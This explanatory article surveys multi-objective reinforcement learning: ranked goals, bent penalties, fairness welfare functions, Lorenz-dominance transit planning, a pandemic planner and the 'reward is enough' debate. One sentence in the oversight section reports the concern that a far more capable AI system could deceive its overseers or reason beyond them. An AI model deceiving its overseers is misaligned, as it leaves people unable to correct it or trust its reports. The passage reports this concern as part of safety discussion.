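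multiplier = (required fall in risk − fall from leaving the lawn alone) / s²

Here s measures how steeply the risk changes as the path moves. If leaving the lawn already reduces the risk enough, the multiplier is zero. Otherwise it is just large enough to achieve the required reduction. The multiplier is also a weight that changes, but the program recalculates it for every adjustment.

Jia and How tuned the fixed weights on the same seven episodes they used for their own method, then tested the three best settings. The table gives averages over three repeats of 60 deliveries.

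| | No steering | Fixed weights | Ranked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 44.3 | 49.7 to 51.0 | 56.0 |
| Metres on lawn per delivery | 9.24 | 6.34 to 6.84 | 2.60 |
| Failures at high steps | 12.0 | 5.7 to 8.3 | 2.0 |
| Metres driven per delivery | 27.2 | 27.4 to 27.7 | 36.9 |

The robot with ranked goals drove about 9 metres further per delivery but did better on every other measure. Jia and How explain that a long trip can cross much more lawn than a short one, so a weight that keeps the goals in the right order on one trip may fail on another. The regional example has the same problem. Any carbon price above $1,667 ranks the four plans by emissions, but a new plan that earns $10m and emits 19 kilotonnes would rank ahead of C only above $10,000.

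The researchers chose trips on which the goals conflict, so the advantage may be smaller on ordinary trips. Every trip also had a paved route at most 1.61 times as long as the shortest route, so the study doesn't show what happens when following a ranking requires a very large sacrifice.

Fixed weights did about as well when the penalties were similar in size from one run to the next. A robot arm that moved dishes succeeded in 81 per cent of runs with ranked goals and 78 per cent with a tuned weight, a difference that could be chance. In an obstacle course, both methods reached 100 per cent success, but the fixed weight did so only at a value of 1, while the corresponding setting of the ranking method worked anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000.

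The results were also sensitive to the weights in a small test with walls and a lawn. Weights of 30 on walls and 3 on grass prevented every collision, but when Jia and How raised the weight on grass to 10, the path entered a wall in 189 of 200 runs. The case for ranking is therefore strongest when a designer can't predict how large the penalties will be.

### Bending the score

A designer can also keep a single score and make it non-linear. Suppose the reward charges nothing for emissions up to 60 kilotonnes and $4,000 for each tonne above that. Plan D scores 50, B scores 40, C scores 20 and A scores −60, so D wins. It also beats the 80:20 lottery between B and C, which scores 36 on average. Unlike a strict limit, this penalty would let plan B win if its profit rose above $90m.

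Multiplying components, as in the AI Economist's equality times productivity, favours plans that do reasonably well on everything. So does a *worst-off rule*, which scores a plan by its weakest component. To apply either to the region, the planner can rescale each component from 0 for the worst of the four plans to 1 for the best:

| Plan | Profit | Emissions | Households | Product | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
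| A | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.375 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.375 |

Both rules select D, the only plan that isn't the worst on any component. But the zeros depend on which plans are in the table. Suppose the planner adds plan E from the normalisation example, which emits 260 kilotonnes, and suppose E leaves 6,000 households without reliable supply. Plan A's emissions score rises to 0.67 and its weakest score to 0.4, so the worst-off rule now selects A. The product still selects D.

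An advantage of products over sums is that changing a component's units doesn't affect the ranking. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, mention this as an argument for the *Nash social welfare function*, which multiplies the utilities of all the people or groups affected. The ranking still depends on where each scale's zero is set. If the possible outcomes for two groups are (8, 1) and (3, 3), the equal one has the higher product, 9 against 8. If the second group's scale starts one point lower, the outcomes become (8, 2) and (3, 4), and the originally unequal one has the higher product, 16 against 12.

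### Fairness between groups

Worst-off rules and similar methods make more sense for groups of people than for profit and emissions, because each group's benefits can be measured in the same units. Suppose a planner can give two towns benefits of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). No fixed weights select the equal plan, because if the weights add up to 1, the equal plan scores 4 and one of the unequal plans scores at least 5.

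A rule that maximises the worst-off group's score selects the equal plan, but it would also prefer (4, 4) to (3.9, 100). The *generalised Gini welfare function* is less extreme. It sorts the groups from worst-off to best-off and gives the largest weight to the worst-off, whichever group that is (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025, *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*). With weights of two thirds and one third, the equal plan scores 4 and the others score 3.3.

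Siddique and colleagues prove that at least one policy that is best under this function is also best under some fixed weights. This holds if the agent may choose at random. Choosing between the two unequal plans with equal probability gives each town 5 on average, which is better than the equal plan and is also a best choice under equal weights. The result fails if the planner has to pick a single plan, because the equal plan is then best under the function but not under any fixed weights.

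Fairness rules can also require an agent to track what each group has already received. In one example, the first group has received 10 and the second nothing. The agent can now give (0, 10) or (5, 5), and the weights are 0.8 for the worse-off group and 0.2 for the other. If only the new benefits count, the equal split scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2. But when past benefits are included, giving (0, 10) brings the totals to (10, 10), which scores 10, while the equal split brings them to (15, 5), which scores 7, so the agent should give everything to the second group.

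*Lorenz dominance* compares outcomes without weights. The planner sorts the groups from worst-off to best-off and keeps a running total of their benefits in that order. The outcome (5, 3) gives running totals of 3 and 8, while (8, 0) gives 0 and 8. The first outcome dominates because its totals are never lower and one is higher. Many pairs remain unranked. For example, (4, 4) has totals of 4 and 8, and (10, 0) has totals of 0 and 10, so neither dominates.

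Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, tested this criterion on planning public transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam. They divided neighbourhoods by house price into two to ten groups. The agent extends a line across a grid of the city, and its reward is a vector of the share of each group's travel demand that the new stop satisfies. They compared a network that learns from lines that no other line Lorenz-dominates with a Pareto-conditioned network (PCN), which learns from all the Pareto-optimal lines it finds.

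In Xi'an, the Lorenz network always scored higher on total satisfied demand multiplied by equality, as expected, because its training favours such outcomes. But with more than six groups it also did better on hypervolume and expected utility, which don't take fairness into account. Michailidis and colleagues attribute this to the network having fewer lines to learn. With ten groups, PCN ended up with more than 60 lines and the basic Lorenz network with fewer than ten.

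A method that relies on weighted sums did worst, but it had only 30,000 training steps, compared with more than 200,000 in its original tests on large problems, so the result is weak evidence against weighted sums.

Planners can also adjust how strictly the method favours equality. With three groups, the strictest setting produced a line that scored 52, 61 and 47, while the loosest produced one that scored 33, 63 and 50. The fairer line also had the higher total, 160 against 146. However, Lorenz dominance treats all groups alike, so it favours whichever group the line serves worst, even if that group has the most expensive houses.

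### Letting people choose from a set of policies

Weights, limits and rankings all require people to state their preferences before they see what the agent would do. Designers can instead compute many policies and let people choose among the outcomes, as with MORL/D in the supply-chain comparison.

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (Chen and Zilka, 2025) presents a pandemic planner of this kind. Over 50 simulated days, the planner sets closures, vaccination and quarantine at levels from 0 to 10. Its reward vector measures new infections, deaths and economic impact, and the program never combines them into one score. The planner is a PCN, which takes a desired outcome as input and tries to reach it. In the regional example, someone could give such a network the outcome of plan D, $50m and 52 kilotonnes, as its target.

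Chen and Zilka ran the planner with three priorities in a population modelled on the United Kingdom:

| Priority | Aim | What the planner did |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Keep infections below their starting level with as few measures as possible | Moderate measures, below level 3 |
| Health | Get new cases below 10 as quickly as possible | Strict early measures, then gradual easing |
| Economy | Minimise economic loss | No measures, and several times as many infections and deaths |

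Two of these aims include a limit on infections, so the people choosing still have to decide how much illness is acceptable. They also have to understand what each number means. The economic impact in each step is

closure level + 5 × quarantine level × (infected people / susceptible people)

The factor of 5 is a weight inside a component. It makes closures and quarantine equally costly when there is one infected person for every five susceptible people. Chen and Zilka acknowledge that they did not calibrate this measure to real costs. Someone choosing between policies with economic impacts of 50 and 100 therefore can't tell how many jobs or how much income is at stake.

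The formula also assigns no cost to vaccination. Maximum vaccination with no other measures would have the same economic impact as doing nothing and should lead to fewer infections. The planner's policy for the economic priority was therefore probably not Pareto-optimal under its own reward. A council that assumed every option in the set was efficient could have missed a better one.

The infection figures are also approximate. Over ten runs, the simulator's total infections differed from the recorded ones by an average of 29 per cent for the United Kingdom and 91 per cent for the United States. Chen and Zilka recommend using the planner to compare the consequences of different choices rather than to predict case numbers.

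Choosing becomes harder as the set of options grows. A council can compare four energy plans, but few people could compare 60 transport lines on ten criteria. Vamplew and colleagues' 2024 overview adds that consulting or voting takes time and has the known problems of voting systems, and that most algorithms of this kind are efficient only for a small number of objectives. Ambadkar and colleagues trained single networks with up to nine objectives, but those networks take linear weights as input, so a user can't request a compromise that no weights select.

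### The dispute over a single reward

Some researchers doubt that several objectives ever require more than one reward. Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a single reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that acts to minimise hunger, for example, needs perception to identify good nuts and memory to find the ones it has hidden. They write that a reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" and prefer this general approach to special multi-objective methods. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* reports that Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, said after a presentation in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

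Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that linear weights can't reach every good compromise and that a single number can't always represent a lexicographic ranking. They also rejected the claim that a scalar reward is the more general approach, because a scalar reward is a reward vector with one component.

The argument about linear weights is correct but doesn't refute Silver and colleagues, who don't require the reward to be a weighted sum. They point out that a designer can choose a reward to induce any particular behaviour. A reward with the bent emissions penalty is also a single number, and it selects plan D.

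The argument about changing preferences is stronger. Suppose the region's agent learned with both weights at 1 and stored only the four plans' scores, which are −4, 4, −6 and −3. If the council raises the price of household supply from $1,000 to $4,000, the agent can't calculate the new scores from the old ones and has to learn again. An agent that recorded profit, emissions and households separately can calculate that D is now the best plan.

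The 2024 overview describes an agent that adapts to a person's preferences while it works. It learns a set of policies in advance, then watches how the person reacts to each action. If the person seems displeased, it apologises, revises its estimate of their preferences and switches to a policy that fits the new estimate better.

This is a good reason to keep the components separate, but an agent can store them separately and still choose by a weighted total, as the networks that take weights as an input do. Separate components help only with harms that the designer has measured.

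Vamplew and colleagues also argue that keeping reward components separate makes an agent safer and easier to oversee, because it can report which trade-off it made and recognise unfamiliar ones. For example, if a parrot got loose in an automated factory, a system that had never had to weigh an animal's safety against production could ask a person what to do, or shut down. They accept that people might still fail to oversee a system far more capable than themselves, which could deceive them or reason in ways they can't follow.

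### What a single reward can express

Later mathematical work clarified part of the dispute. This work mostly concerns *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates a 2021 result by Abel and colleagues that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markovian reward can express.

Suppose a planner chooses gas or wind for one power station and then for another, and the council will accept two gas stations or two wind stations but not one of each. If the reward for the second station doesn't depend on the choice for the first, the total rewards for the two acceptable plans add up to the same amount as those for the two mixed plans. The acceptable plans therefore can't both score higher than the two mixed ones. The designer can solve the problem by recording the first choice in the state.

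In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate examine rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several components. They prove that a single Markovian reward can rank all policies in the same order as such a rule only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Strict rankings and limits on expected returns aren't equivalent to one, except in special cases such as a limit that every policy meets. The example of the bent penalty is consistent with this result because that penalty applies to the emissions of each plan, not to expected emissions. It selects D, while a limit on expected emissions selects the 80:20 mix of B and C.

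The result depends on requiring the reward to rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate show that if the reward only has to make one policy the best, a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The regional planner could get 1 point for building D and nothing otherwise, but the designer would have to know in advance that D was the right choice. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because agents rarely find the best policy in a complex problem, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

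They also prove that Markovian rewards generally can't express risk aversion, such as preferring a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent risk-averse preferences, but they let the reward depend on everything that has happened so far, so the two claims are compatible.

Designers can often get the same effect by adding the relevant history to the state, such as a running total of emissions or of what each town has received. The agent then has many more states to learn about, because the same year with a different running total is a different state.
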